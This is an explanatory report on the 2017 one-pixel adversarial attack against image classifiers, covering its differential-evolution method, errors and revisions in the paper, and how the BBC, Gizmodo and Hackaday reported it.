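# The one-pixel attack by differential evolution and its reception

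## Adversarial examples and few-pixel attacks before October 2017

A one-pixel attack changes the colour of one pixel in a picture so that an image classifier gives the picture the wrong label. Jiawei Su, Danilo Vasconcellos Vargas and Kouichi Sakurai, of Kyushu University in Japan, named the method in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (October 2017) and reported that it worked on 73.8% of their small test images. They found the pixels and colours with differential evolution, an optimisation method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and builds new ones from the differences between existing ones. They needed only the probabilities the classifier returns. In a later revision they gave rates between 22.6% and 35.2% for cleaner images of the same kind, so the 73.8% figure needs some care.

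Researchers had been altering pictures to produce wrong labels since 2013, and two of them had already tried single pixels in 2016.

### From pixel values to class probabilities

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as numbers, three for each colour pixel (red, green and blue), so a 32 by 32 picture has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers. Programmers usually rescale these numbers first, either to lie between 0 and 1 or to spread around zero. The second method, called normalisation, matters for the 2016 experiment below.

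The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks, which pass an image's pixel values through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The convolutional layers slide one small set of weights across the whole image. A final step, called softmax, turns the network's scores into one positive number per class, and these numbers add up to one. Researchers read them as probabilities. A photograph of a cat might get 0.62 for "cat", 0.31 for "dog" and small values for the other classes. The label is the class with the largest number, and that number is the network's confidence.

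During training, an algorithm computes how the error on example pictures would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient) and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Anyone who has the weights can do the same calculation for a picture's pixels to find which changes would raise the error fastest. Someone who can only submit pictures and read the output has black-box access, and each submission is called a query.

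Two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, recur throughout this report. CIFAR-10 has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its standard test set has 10,000 pictures, but Su and colleagues got many of their results on a different, noisier set that the competition site Kaggle published. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers crop or shrink to about 224 by 224 pixels. One pixel is therefore about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.002% of an ImageNet one.

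### Adversarial examples and three ways to measure a change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier give it the wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given a picture and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with a gradient-based optimiser. This method worked on every network and picture they tried. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a set of ordinary photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice.

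Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes, even when the noise is much larger. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to the handwritten digits of MNIST until people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. Adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread brought accuracy to zero. They concluded that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling around a picture would rarely hit. Examples made for one network also often worked on another, even one trained on different pictures, so the pockets were not an accident of one training run.

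These attacks all happen after training. In a different attack, researchers at the University of Fribourg altered one pixel in training images, which corrupts what the network learns.

Which change is smallest depends on how one measures size. Szegedy and colleagues used the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all the numbers in the picture. The L-infinity norm is the largest single difference, so a limit on it caps how much each number may change but allows all of them to change. An L0 limit caps how many pixels may change, but not by how much.

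The L0, L2 and L-infinity sizes of a change can differ widely. Turning one black pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture white changes three numbers from 0 to 1, which gives an L2 size of √3, about 1.73. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, gives almost the same L2 size, about 1.74. But the L-infinity size is 1 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, and the L0 count is one pixel in the first and 1,024 in the second. Su and colleagues fixed the count at one, three or five pixels and let the colour take any value, so the one-pixel version of their attack has the smallest possible L0 size, but its L-infinity size can reach the maximum of 1.

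### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave too much like linear functions. Earlier guesses had attributed them to the networks' extreme non-linearity.

Their argument starts from a classifier that computes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs and picks a label by the sign of the result. Adding a change η to the picture x moves the sum by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the most damaging change moves every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, this moves the sum by ε·m·n. The L-infinity size of the change stays at ε, while its effect on the sum grows with the number of inputs. Changing every input of a CIFAR-10 picture by one step in 255 moves the sum by about 12m,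 as much as moving twelve average inputs across their whole range, though nobody would see the difference.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an exact formula for this dependence. Changing the sum w·x to its opposite requires moving every input by 2|w·x| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. With many inputs, the divisor is large and the move is small. If only one pixel can change, the divisor includes three weights instead of 3,072, so the move must be about a thousand times as large for typical weights. A one-pixel attack on a linear classifier therefore seems unlikely to work unless the image is already close to a decision boundary (where the label switches) or the pixel has unusually large weights. Su and colleagues later suggested, based on their results, that the accumulation of small changes was not needed to explain adversarial examples.

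Goodfellow and colleagues based an attack, the fast gradient sign method, on their argument. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to every input value, keeps only the signs, and moves each value by ε in the direction of its sign. This takes one gradient computation. With ε at 0.1 on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered pictures and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. They took the success of such a crude method as evidence for their linear explanation of adversarial examples.

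*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted", although it offered a different perspective. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported measurements that contradicted one of the explanation's assumptions, that a picture and its adversarial version lie in the same region of the input space, within which the network is exactly linear. In 2017, people still usually thought of an adversarial example as an image with a faint pattern spread over all of it.

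Attacks under an L0 limit also existed. The best known, the Jacobian saliency map attack of Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, used the network's derivatives to pick influential pixels. In the example that Su and colleagues reproduced, it changed about 4% of the image's pixels.

### Single random pixels, December 2016

In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), Nina Narodytska and Shiva Prasad Kasiviswanathan, then at Samsung Research America, asked whether changing one pixel could force a wrong label, and how strong the change had to be. Their method used no derivatives. They called a pixel "critical" if changing it made the network mislabel the image.

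In their test, they took an image that the network labelled correctly and picked a pixel at random. They replaced each of its three colour values with a fixed number p, keeping the sign of the original value (some values are negative after normalisation), and checked whether the network now mislabelled the image. They repeated this half as many times as the image has pixels, or 512 times for a CIFAR-10 picture, and used the share of trials that produced a wrong label to estimate the share of critical pixels. The method needs only the label, not the probabilities.

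They drew 1,000 random test images from each of CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN (digits in colour) and STL10 (objects at 96 by 96 pixels). They attacked Network-in-Network and VGG, two standard convolutional designs of the time, with p set to 1, 5, 10 and 100.

Even at p = 1, altering one pixel changed the predicted label from automobile to truck in one image and from cat to dog in another. Critical pixels became more common as p grew, and on CIFAR-10 with p = 100 almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels were critical. MNIST and STL10 had fewer critical pixels. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attributed this to the empty background that fills most of a digit image and to the higher resolution of STL10, which makes each pixel matter less.

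That 80% is a share of pixels, whereas Su and colleagues published the share of images in which at least one pixel works. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan plotted this second rate as well but gave no number for it in their text. It must have been almost 80% or higher, because an image with no critical pixel counts as 0% in the average and no image can count as more than 100%. Blind guessing therefore succeeded on a larger share of images than the 73.8% reported in October 2017.

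The comparison is partly unfair because, as the two authors acknowledged, their test did not keep the new values within the range possible in a real picture. The rival method, the fast gradient sign method, was effective on the same CIFAR-10 networks with changes of 0.2, so a value of 100 was almost certainly far outside that range. A weighted sum with one enormous input mostly reflects that input, so a wrong label is not very surprising. The results for p = 1 are more informative, but the text gives only the pictures of the automobile and the cat for them, and the rates are in the charts.

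For ImageNet they changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture, with larger values of p and up to 5,000 trials per image. As before, larger changes made it easier to find sets that worked.

### From one pixel to about thirty

The out-of-range values led them to a second method, a greedy local search that chooses its pixels carefully so that it can use valid colours. Unlike the first method, it also needs the network's probability for the correct class.

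The search begins with a random tenth of the pixel locations. It tries the strong change p at each location separately and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. This test is the only use of p, which never appears in the final image. The search then alters the five locations with the largest effect more mildly, multiplying their existing values by 1.5 and wrapping any result outside the valid range back into it. If the label is now wrong, the search stops. Otherwise it repeats the process in small squares around those five pixels, for at most 150 rounds. A pixel that has just been altered is excluded from the next 30 rounds.

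Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared this search with the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10. They trained each network design with and without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the values passing between layers.

| Network | Error on unaltered images | Error after local search | Pixels changed, on average | Error after fast gradient sign method (all pixels changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
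| Network-in-Network, with batch normalisation | 11.65% | 97.63% | 3.75% (about 38) | 70.69% |
| VGG, with batch normalisation | 11.62% | 97.51% | 3.16% (about 32) | no successful images |
| Network-in-Network, without | 16.54% | 97.89% | 3.24% (about 33) | 93.67% |
| VGG, without | 19.79% | 97.98% | 2.99% (about 31) | 90.93% |

The error rates after the attack include images the network already misclassified, so they slightly overstate the attack's success. On ImageNet the search changed around 0.5% of the pixels, or a couple of hundred. It was slower than the gradient method, taking 0.68 seconds per CIFAR-10 image against 0.01 for the first network in the table. Training on adversarial images improved resistance to the attack by only one or two percentage points.

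The search had no access to the network's true gradient, but its queries recovered some of the information in it. When the pixels of ImageNet pictures were ranked by the size of that gradient, the top tenth contained more than 23% of the pixels the search had picked, compared with about 10% expected from a random choice.

### The claim that nobody had measured it

In the first version of their paper, Su and colleagues named this work as the only earlier mention of a one-pixel attack they were aware of, and called its one-pixel step "almost equivalent to a random search". They added that the work contained no formal treatment of the one-pixel case and no quantitative results on how well the attack worked.

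The remark about random search is fair, since the locations were random and each got one fixed colour. The rest does not match the December 2016 preprint, which formally defines a critical pixel, includes pseudocode, uses a thousand images from each of four collections, and charts two rates, giving a number in the text for one of them.

Su and colleagues' claim was too strong, though they have a partial excuse. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2017) dropped the single-pixel experiment from the revised version of *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that they published at a computer vision workshop, leaving only the local search and its tables. Su and colleagues cite this version in their later revision, so a reader who checks the claim there will find no one-pixel rates. But in October 2017 Su and colleagues described the one-pixel step as a starting point for the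 attack on about 30 pixels, and that step appears only in the preprint. They had probably seen the preprint, or at least a description of it.

They could reasonably have made a narrower claim. The 2016 experiment fixed the colour in advance and used its queries to try different locations, without using the probabilities to decide where to look next. It therefore did not clearly show how often one pixel is enough when the search can choose any colour that an image file can hold.

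## How the attack finds a pixel with differential evolution (October 2017)

A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, each with 256 possible levels of red, green and blue, so there are about 17.2 billion ways to change one pixel. Su and colleagues searched positions and colours together, using the network's outputs to decide what to try next. With their later settings, a search for one wrong label takes at most 40,400 queries.

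### The optimisation problem

Su and colleagues write a picture as a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xn) and the probability that the network gives to the correct class t as f_t(x). The attacker adds a second list, the perturbation e(x), and tries to make the probability of a chosen wrong class, adv, as large as possible. Most earlier attacks limited the length of the perturbation:

maximise f_adv(x + e(x)), subject to ‖e(x)‖ ≤ L

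The few-pixel attack limits a count instead:

maximise f_adv(x + e(x)), subject to ‖e(x)‖₀ ≤ d

The small zero marks an L0 limit, with d set to 1, 3 or 5 pixels.

Su and colleagues also describe the attack geometrically. If each entry of x is one pixel, changing one pixel moves the picture along a line parallel to one of the n axes. The attack therefore searches n lines that cross at the original picture, whereas earlier attacks searched a small ball around it. This description is exact for greyscale pictures. The algorithm is the same for colour pictures, but a colour pixel holds three numbers, so each position in a CIFAR-10 picture has a three-dimensional block of possible colours, and a three-pixel attack searches nine dimensions rather than the three that Su and colleagues mention.

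### Five numbers and 400 starting guesses

Differential evolution works on lists of numbers, so each candidate attack must be written as a list. Su and colleagues use five numbers per pixel: the column x, the row y, and the red, green and blue values. The candidate (13, 8, 160, 90, 50) represents a change to the pixel in column 13, row 8. A three-pixel candidate has 15 numbers and a five-pixel candidate has 25. This encoding enforces the L0 limit because the length of the list sets the maximum number of pixels that can change.

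The paper is a little vague about whether the last three numbers are the pixel's new colour or an amount to add to the old one. The starting values suggest a new colour because they centre on 128, the middle of the range, whereas amounts to add would more naturally centre on zero.

The search begins with 400 candidates. The program draws their coordinates uniformly at random from 1 to 32, or from 1 to 227 for ImageNet pictures, which Su and colleagues resized to 227 by 227 pixels. It draws the colour values from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 128. The standard deviation was 75 in the October 2017 version and 127 in the later revisions.

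With a standard deviation of 127, about 32% of the colour values drawn fall below 0 or above 255, so roughly two thirds of the starting candidates have at least one impossible value. With a standard deviation of 75, about a quarter do. The method section gives no rule for these cases, so anyone who rebuilds the attack has to choose one. The simplest is clipping, which replaces an impossible value with the nearest valid one. At a standard deviation of 127, clipping would set almost a third of the starting colour values to exactly 0 or 255, so the search would begin with many fully saturated pixels. This side effect might help the attack, since the successful colour changes turned out to be large.

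### Building a new candidate from three old ones

In each round, called a generation, the algorithm makes 400 new candidates, the children. To make a child it picks three existing candidates at random, a, b and c, and computes

child = a + F · (b − c)

Su and colleagues set the scale factor F to 0.5 in the standard rule, which Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price introduced with differential evolution in the 1990s. The table shows one worked example, and its last row uses a variant of the rule with a plus sign inside the brackets.

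| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 12 | 200 | 40 | 30 |
| b | 20 | 8 | 100 | 220 | 60 |
| c | 14 | 16 | 180 | 120 | 20 |
| b − c | 6 | −8 | −80 | 100 | 40 |
| half of b − c | 3 | −4 | −40 | 50 | 20 |
| **child, standard rule** | 13 | 8 | 160 | 90 | 50 |
| child, with a plus | 27 | 24 | 340 | 210 | 70 |

Under the standard rule, the child takes a's pixel, moves it three columns right and four rows up (counting rows from the top), and makes the colour less red and more green. The distance between b and c sets the size of the move. At the start the candidates are scattered over the whole picture, and a typical move is about six pixels in each direction and, with the wider colour distribution, about 90 colour levels. If the candidates later gather around one pixel with similar colours, b − c becomes small and the children differ only slightly from what already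 works, so the step size shrinks without a preset schedule.

All the numbers in the example happen to be whole. Halving an odd difference gives a fraction, though, and a position has to be a whole number, so the program must also round at some point.

Differential evolution usually has another step here, called crossover, which combines the child with the existing candidate it will compete against, taking some of the five numbers from each. If the existing candidate were (11, 9, 90, 200, 10), crossover might produce (11, 9, 160, 200, 50), which keeps that candidate's position and green value and takes red and blue from the child. Su and colleagues left crossover out, so the child takes no values from the existing candidate, and position and colour almost always change together. This makes it harder to keep a promising pixel while trying other colours for it, at least until the population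 has gathered around that pixel.

### The plus sign in the early versions

The October 2017 paper and an intermediate revision give the child as a + F · (b + c), which Su and colleagues introduced as "the usual DE formula". The usual formula has a minus sign, a + F · (b − c), and the October 2019 text has it right.

With the plus sign, the formula would often produce invalid values. In the example it gives a red value of 340, when the maximum is 255. With F at 0.5, adding b and c doubles the values on average. The starting coordinates average 16.5, so the average child would sit in column 33, row 33 of a picture that has only 32 columns and 32 rows. Its average colour value would be 256. Nearly four in five children of the first generation would fall outside the picture.

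The search also could not converge under the plus rule. If all 400 candidates had gathered at (13, 8, 160, 90, 50), the standard rule would return that same point, since b − c is zero. The plus rule would return (26, 16, 320, 180, 100), a different pixel with an impossible colour.

A misprint is the most likely explanation, because the description calls the rule the usual one and the later text has the right sign. The published results don't prove this, since the selection step described next would hide a good deal of the damage from a bad mutation rule.

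The standard rule also needs a way to handle out-of-range values, though less often. If a is near the right edge and b − c points right, the child can fall outside the picture. Counting only coordinates, about three in ten first-generation children fall outside it.

### Selection and stopping

Once the program has 400 children, it alters the picture according to each one, submits the altered pictures to the network and reads the probabilities. It then compares each child with the candidate that has the same number in the list and keeps whichever produces the higher probability for the target class. Suppose the target class is "dog" and the network gives it a probability of 0.12 for candidate 57. If the probability for child 57 is 0.30, the child replaces the candidate. If it is 0.10, the candidate stays.

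These one-to-one contests keep the population varied. An algorithm that ranked all 800 candidates and kept the best 400 might soon fill the population with near-copies of one early success. With one-to-one contests, a mediocre candidate survives until its own rival beats it, so the search can keep exploring several parts of the picture at once. Su and colleagues give this as a reason to expect differential evolution to find better solutions than a greedy search, which can get stuck at the first decent answer.

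Selection also means that no place in the list ever gets worse. Su and colleagues plotted the fitness, which was the probability of the true class, over 100 generations for successfully attacked pictures, 30 from CIFAR-10 and 15 from ImageNet. The search tries to lower this probability. It fell smoothly for some pictures and dropped suddenly between two generations for others. The average never rose, which they took as a sign that the evolution was working as expected. But the best candidate's fitness can't rise under this selection rule, even if the children are random guesses, so the plots are weak evidence that the mutation step contributes much.

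The search ends after a fixed number of generations, or earlier if the probabilities pass a threshold. Both limits changed between versions, along with the other settings discussed above.

| Setting | October 2017 | Intermediate revision | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of starting colours | 75 | 127 | 127 |
| Sign in the mutation formula | plus | plus | minus |
| Maximum number of generations | 75 | 100 | 100 |
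| Target-class probability that ends a CIFAR-10 search | 99% | 50% | 90% |

A class with more than 50% is certain to be the network's label, so a threshold of 50% ends the search soon after the attack has succeeded. With a threshold of 90% or 99%, the search continues after the label has changed, to make the network more confident in the wrong answer. This takes more queries and raises the reported confidence. In October 2017, with the 99% threshold, Su and colleagues reported an average confidence of 98.7% for successful attacks. In the final version, with the 90% threshold, the average for one pixel was about 74%. Differences in the networks and pictures may account for some of that fall, but the two averages don't measure quite the same thing because the thresholds differ.

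The same caution applies to a comparison within the final version. For the original CIFAR-10 test set, Su and colleagues stopped the search as soon as the target class overtook the original class. The average confidence was between 51% and 60%, lower than on the noisier Kaggle set. They took the lower confidence, along with lower success rates, as a sign that the networks resisted the attack better on clean pictures. But the new stopping rule would be enough to explain the lower confidence, since it ends the search at about the point where the label flips.

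The rule could also end a targeted search too early. Suppose the original class "cat" has fallen to 0.28 and the target "dog" has risen to 0.30, while "frog" is at 0.42. The search stops because "dog" has overtaken "cat", but the label is "frog", so the attempt counts as a failure. Su and colleagues saw some pictures end up in a wrong class other than the target and did not count them as targeted successes. It is unclear how many of those would have reached the target with more generations.

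### Raising a target class or lowering the true one

The fitness, the number that decides these contests, took two forms. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments it was the probability of the target class, which the search tried to raise. Su and colleagues ran nine searches for each picture, one for every wrong class, and counted the untargeted attack on that picture as successful if at least one search succeeded.

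ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, and a search for each would take about 40 million queries per picture. Su, Vargas and Sakurai instead ran a single search per picture, using the probability of the true class as the fitness to minimize. The search stopped when that probability fell below 5%. They then checked whether another class had a higher probability. The check is necessary because, with 1,000 classes, the true class can have less than 5% and still be the highest.

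Lowering the true class is a slightly indirect way to change a label. Imagine two candidates:

- One leaves the true class at 0.42 and lifts a wrong class to 0.45. The label has changed.
- The other leaves the true class at 0.30, with the best wrong class at 0.28. The label is still right.

The second candidate has the better fitness, so it would replace the first if the two competed, and the search would lose a successful attack. It might still find another, since the true class now has a lower probability. A fitness that measured the gap between the true class and the most probable wrong class would favor the first candidate. The fitness that Su and colleagues chose also does not reward raising the probability of any particular wrong class, which they give as the reason for the low confidence of the successful ImageNet attacks, 22.91% on average.

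They tried both approaches on the original CIFAR-10 test set, running either nine targeted searches per picture or one untargeted search. For each of the three networks, the two success rates were within about three percentage points of each other, although the targeted attack used 300 pictures and the untargeted one used 500. Someone who wants any wrong label can therefore avoid most of the queries by running the untargeted search.

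### Why the search needs no gradient

Su and colleagues call the method "semi-black-box" because it needs the network's output probabilities but not its weights or design. The attack would not work on a service that returned only the label, because the algorithm chooses between parents and children by comparing probabilities.

The form of the problem is another reason not to use the gradient. A gradient describes the effect of changing a number by a tiny amount. A pixel's colour can change in small steps, but its position can't, because moving from column 12 to column 13 means restoring one pixel and altering another. The gradient at the original picture can still rank pixels by how much a small change to each would matter, and in the 2016 local search, the pixels that worked were more common among those with large gradients. But a one-pixel attack needs large changes, and the effect of a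 small change doesn't reliably predict the effect of turning a dark pixel white.

Differential evolution treats all five numbers alike and relies only on which of two candidates did better. It can therefore search position and colour together and attack networks that have no usable gradient. Su and colleagues cite a non-differentiable type of network developed earlier by Vargas and Junichi Murata.

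Su and colleagues also mention a problem with ordinary networks. Sometimes a network gives one class a probability of exactly 1 and every other class 0, and then the gradient can't be calculated. In October 2017 they reported that a few generations of differential evolution easily moved the probabilities away from these values. At first every candidate gets the same score, so the contests don't help, and the search amounts to random guessing until one altered picture gets a probability slightly different from 0. Selection can then favor that picture. That a few generations were enough suggests that such pixels aren't rare, at least in the pictures they tried.

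Their claim that differential evolution is more likely than gradient descent to find the best solution is less secure. They support it with general arguments and earlier comparisons of optimisation methods, but whether it holds depends on the problem. The mutation rule combines pixel positions as if they were ordinary quantities. In the worked example, the child lands on pixel (13, 8), which none of its three parents had tried. Combining positions makes sense if neighbouring pixels tend to have similar effects on the network. Otherwise, the child's position is little better than a random one, and the search relies mostly on the number of tries.

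A search can fail even when a working pixel exists, because it tests only 400 starting candidates and their descendants. Su and colleagues noted in 2017 that running the algorithm again might raise the success rate. Missing a working pixel is a bigger concern for ImageNet, where they kept the same population although the resized pictures have about 50 times as many positions. The starting candidates could cover at most 39% of the positions in a CIFAR-10 picture, but less than 1% in an ImageNet one.

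### How many queries it takes

The first 400 candidates need one query each, and every generation needs 400 more. With 100 generations, the limit is 400 + 100 × 400 = 40,400 queries for each target class, or 363,600 for all nine target classes of one CIFAR-10 picture. With the 75 generations used in October 2017, the limits are 30,400 and 273,600.

Su and colleagues reported much lower averages. They tested three networks on CIFAR-10, namely Network-in-Network, VGG16 and the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), which uses convolutional layers in place of most pooling layers. They also attacked a version of AlexNet on ImageNet.

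| Network | Average queries per adversarial image | Equivalent in generations | Average change per colour channel (maximum 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 16,000 | 40 | 123 |
| Network-in-Network | 12,400 | 31 | 133 |
| VGG16 | 20,000 | 50 | 145 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 25,600 | 64 | 158 |

"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" calculates the number of queries as the population size times the number of generations, which leaves out the 400 queries used to evaluate the initial population. Every average in the table is an exact multiple of 400, so the average number of generations was probably rounded before it was multiplied by 400.

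These averages can only cover successful searches. On AllConv, about one targeted search in five succeeded. A failed search never reaches the 90% threshold, so it always runs for the full 100 generations and uses 40,000 queries by the paper's count. With four in five searches taking that many, the average over all searches would be at least 32,000, but the table lists 16,000. Including the failures, the average is about 35,000 queries per search, or some 317,000 for all nine target classes of one picture. An attacker doesn't know in advance which searches will fail, so the figures that include failures are the better guide to how many queries a targeted attack needs.

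This is feasible on a researcher's own computer because a small network can process many CIFAR-10 pictures at once. Attacking the 500 pictures that Su and colleagues used for AllConv would still take roughly 160 million queries.

Later software often uses far smaller settings. In Torchattacks, a library of attacks for the PyTorch programming framework, the one-pixel attack defaults to a population of 10 and 10 steps. By the same arithmetic, that is 110 queries, less than 0.3% of the paper's 40,400. If few pictures change their label under these defaults, that result comes from a much weaker search than the paper's.

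### How large the colour changes are

The last column of the table gives the average change to the red, green and blue values of the altered pixel. Su and colleagues chose this measure because they doubted that the usual norms reflect what people notice. The averages run from 48% of the full range on AllConv to 62% on AlexNet. Two random colour values differ by about a third of the range on average, so the successful changes were much larger than random recolouring would produce, at least if the original pixels had a wide mix of colours.

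A mid-grey pixel, with 128 in every channel, can change by at most 128 in any channel. The higher averages, 145 and 158, are therefore possible only if many of the altered pixels began well away from the middle of the range and the search moved them a long way towards the opposite end. A typical change of this size turns a dark pixel nearly white.

The fitness function ignores how visible a change is, so a slight tint and a bright dot score the same if they give the target class the same probability. Su and colleagues argued that changing as few pixels as possible is a direct way to keep an attack from being noticed. But in October 2017 they also discussed a picture of a dog that could be misclassified as any of the nine other classes by changing one pixel, and remarked that a careful viewer could still spot the altered pixels. The same group later added a distortion limit to the fitness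 function in *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution*. That attack changes more pixels than the one-pixel attack, but each change is harder to see.

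## How the press and later surveys reported the result, 2017–2026

Su and colleagues posted their preprint on 24 October 2017. Three days later Michael Tsai copied the abstract onto his software blog, and general news outlets soon covered the paper.

Su and colleagues' abstract for this first version explains some of the later misreporting. A journalist who read only the abstract would have learned the 73.8% success rate and the 98.7% average confidence, but not which image collection was used, or that the test covered 1,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and a single network. Su and colleagues also wrote there that the method "works with a broader classes of DNN models" (DNN stands for deep neural network), a claim about which networks the method could be run on, though they had run it on only one.

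It also stated that the output of a deep network "is not continuous". Taken literally, this is wrong for ordinary convolutional networks. Their class probabilities change continuously as a pixel's colour changes, and only the predicted label changes abruptly, when one class overtakes another. In a later version, Su and colleagues wrote instead that relatively small changes can easily alter the output. They also named CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in the abstract, but the first press reports had already appeared.

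### The BBC's taxi and stealth bomber

The BBC's *AI image recognition fooled by single pixel change* opened with a computer mistaking a picture of a taxi for a dog. The article's main figure, "about 74%" of the test images, is a fair rounding of 73.8% and is correctly described as a share of images. It did not mention how small the images were.

The article also mentioned a stealth bomber labeled "dog". CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, with none specifically for taxis or stealth bombers, so the correct labels would have been "automobile" and "airplane". The errors were real, but the network could distinguish far fewer kinds of objects than the examples suggest.

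A bigger problem is that the BBC called the systems the researchers tested widely used and "state-of-the-art", and said the attacks caught out all of them. In the public version of the paper, the researchers tested one network, which they had trained themselves and which classified 86.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. Residual networks, a deeper design from 2015, had already passed 93% on CIFAR-10.

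The plural may have come from Su himself, who told the BBC that he knew of "no data-set or network that is much more robust than others". Testing one network on one data set can't support that comparison. He may already have had results for more networks, since the second version of the paper, out by January 2018, covered three. A later revision reported success rates between 63.53% and 72.85% on those three CIFAR-10 networks, which fits his remark about networks reasonably well. His remark about data sets fits the results badly, since the group's success rate on ImageNet was 41.22% at first and 16.04% after correction.

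Su also told the BBC that adversarial images sit near the boundaries between a network's decisions, so a small change moves them across. The attack alters few pixels, but it usually changes their colour by a large amount.

The BBC's other expert was Anish Athalye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had not worked on the one-pixel attack. He said that adversarial examples were not "some weird 'corner case'", because his group had made a single object that kept fooling a network from different viewpoints. This was a 3D-printed turtle that one system labelled a rifle, and the BBC correctly credited it to Athalye and his colleagues. His evidence came from the turtle, but in an article about single pixels, a reader could easily take his remark to mean that a one-pixel change also works from different viewpoints, which neither group had shown.

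### How one pixel got the credit for a turtle

Gizmodo's Australian site went further and merged the one-pixel attack with MIT's 3D-printed turtle. It reported that Japanese researchers had made an object-recognition system classify the turtle as a rifle, and that "they did it by changing a single pixel". It gave success rates of 74% for one pixel and 87% for five, both from the first version of Su's paper, then quoted Athalye as a co-author of "the MIT paper", which it had not introduced. The article credited Quartz, which had drawn on MIT Technology Review, so the mix-up may not have started with Gizmodo.

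Vanian (2017), in *Why Google's Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle*, reported on the MIT work for Fortune on 8 November, a week after MIT publicised it. Athalye's team used an algorithm to alter an image of a turtle in ways that people would not notice, then printed the turtle in 3D. The classifier still classified photographs and video of the printed turtle as a rifle. The algorithm had allowed in advance for poor lighting and shifts in colour. The team altered the colouring of the turtle's whole surface, whereas Su and colleagues changed one pixel in an image file.

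A one-pixel attack could not have produced the turtle. A printed object has no pixels until a camera photographs it, and a spot on its shell lands on a different pixel, or on several, whenever the camera moves. Attacking a photograph of the turtle with one pixel would require changing the file after the camera took it and before the classifier read it. Gizmodo's article gave the size of the attacked image as 1,024 pixels, a clue to the error because any ordinary photograph is far larger.

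The mistake changed what readers had reason to fear. Gizmodo asked what would happen if a security robot reported a turtle as a serious threat, or if somebody disguised a weapon as a turtle, and it mentioned Knightscope's robots and body cameras from Motorola and Axon. Vanian raised similar worries about airport scanners and home security cameras, while noting that Athalye conceded they were speculation. Such worries concern physical objects in front of a camera, so they bear some relation to the MIT experiment, but they have almost nothing to do with an attack on a stored image that needs the network's probabilities for thousands of trial pictures.

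### Hackaday's criticism and its error

Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists, published a sceptical piece in April 2018 after a reader sent in a YouTube video about the attack. The writer had looked at the paper and made two objections.

Hackaday argued that each pixel matters in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, especially after a convolution step that looks at a window only a few pixels wide. This is a good point, because the first layer of Su's CIFAR-10 networks used windows three or five pixels wide, and in a three-by-three window the altered pixel is one of nine. Around the same time, a reader on a forum for people learning about neural networks had expected a convolution to make a single pixel irrelevant. That would be true if the window took a plain average over a large area, but the windows are small and training can give any position in them a large weight.

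The paper contained strong evidence against the objection about size, which Hackaday did not mention. The version its writer probably read, judging by the 68% figure, also reported success on 41.22% of ImageNet pictures, which are about 50 times larger. Su and colleagues later revised the ImageNet rate down to 16.04%, which made the objection stronger than it had been when Hackaday raised it.

Its other objection rested on a mistake. Hackaday wrote that the networks had "somewhere around a 68% classification success rate", and concluded that they were unsure about many pictures to begin with, so that moving them from a marginal first choice to a second should not be hard. The 68% was the attack's success rate. Su and colleagues gave it in their abstract as 68.36%, which is the average over the three CIFAR-10 networks. The accuracies on unaltered pictures were in the top row of their results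 table:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Attack success, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 86.94% | 68.71% |
| Network-in-Network | 87.70% | 72.85% |
| VGG16 | 85.45% | 63.53% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 57.26% | 41.23% |

Only the ImageNet network was weaker than Hackaday thought, and Hackaday was writing about the small pictures.

Hackaday's conclusion could still be partly right, since a network can be accurate overall and have low confidence on particular pictures. But hesitation between two classes does not seem to be the full explanation. In the paper, targeted searches on the three CIFAR-10 networks succeeded between 17% and 23% of the time. With nine wrong labels per picture, that works out to between two and three reachable wrong labels for every picture that could be fooled at all. If the attack only moved doubtful pictures to their second most likely label,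 the usual number would be one. On the other hand, Su and colleagues later found much lower success rates on cleaner pictures, which Hackaday's writer could not have known and which fits the writer's suspicion that doubtful pictures made the attack easier.

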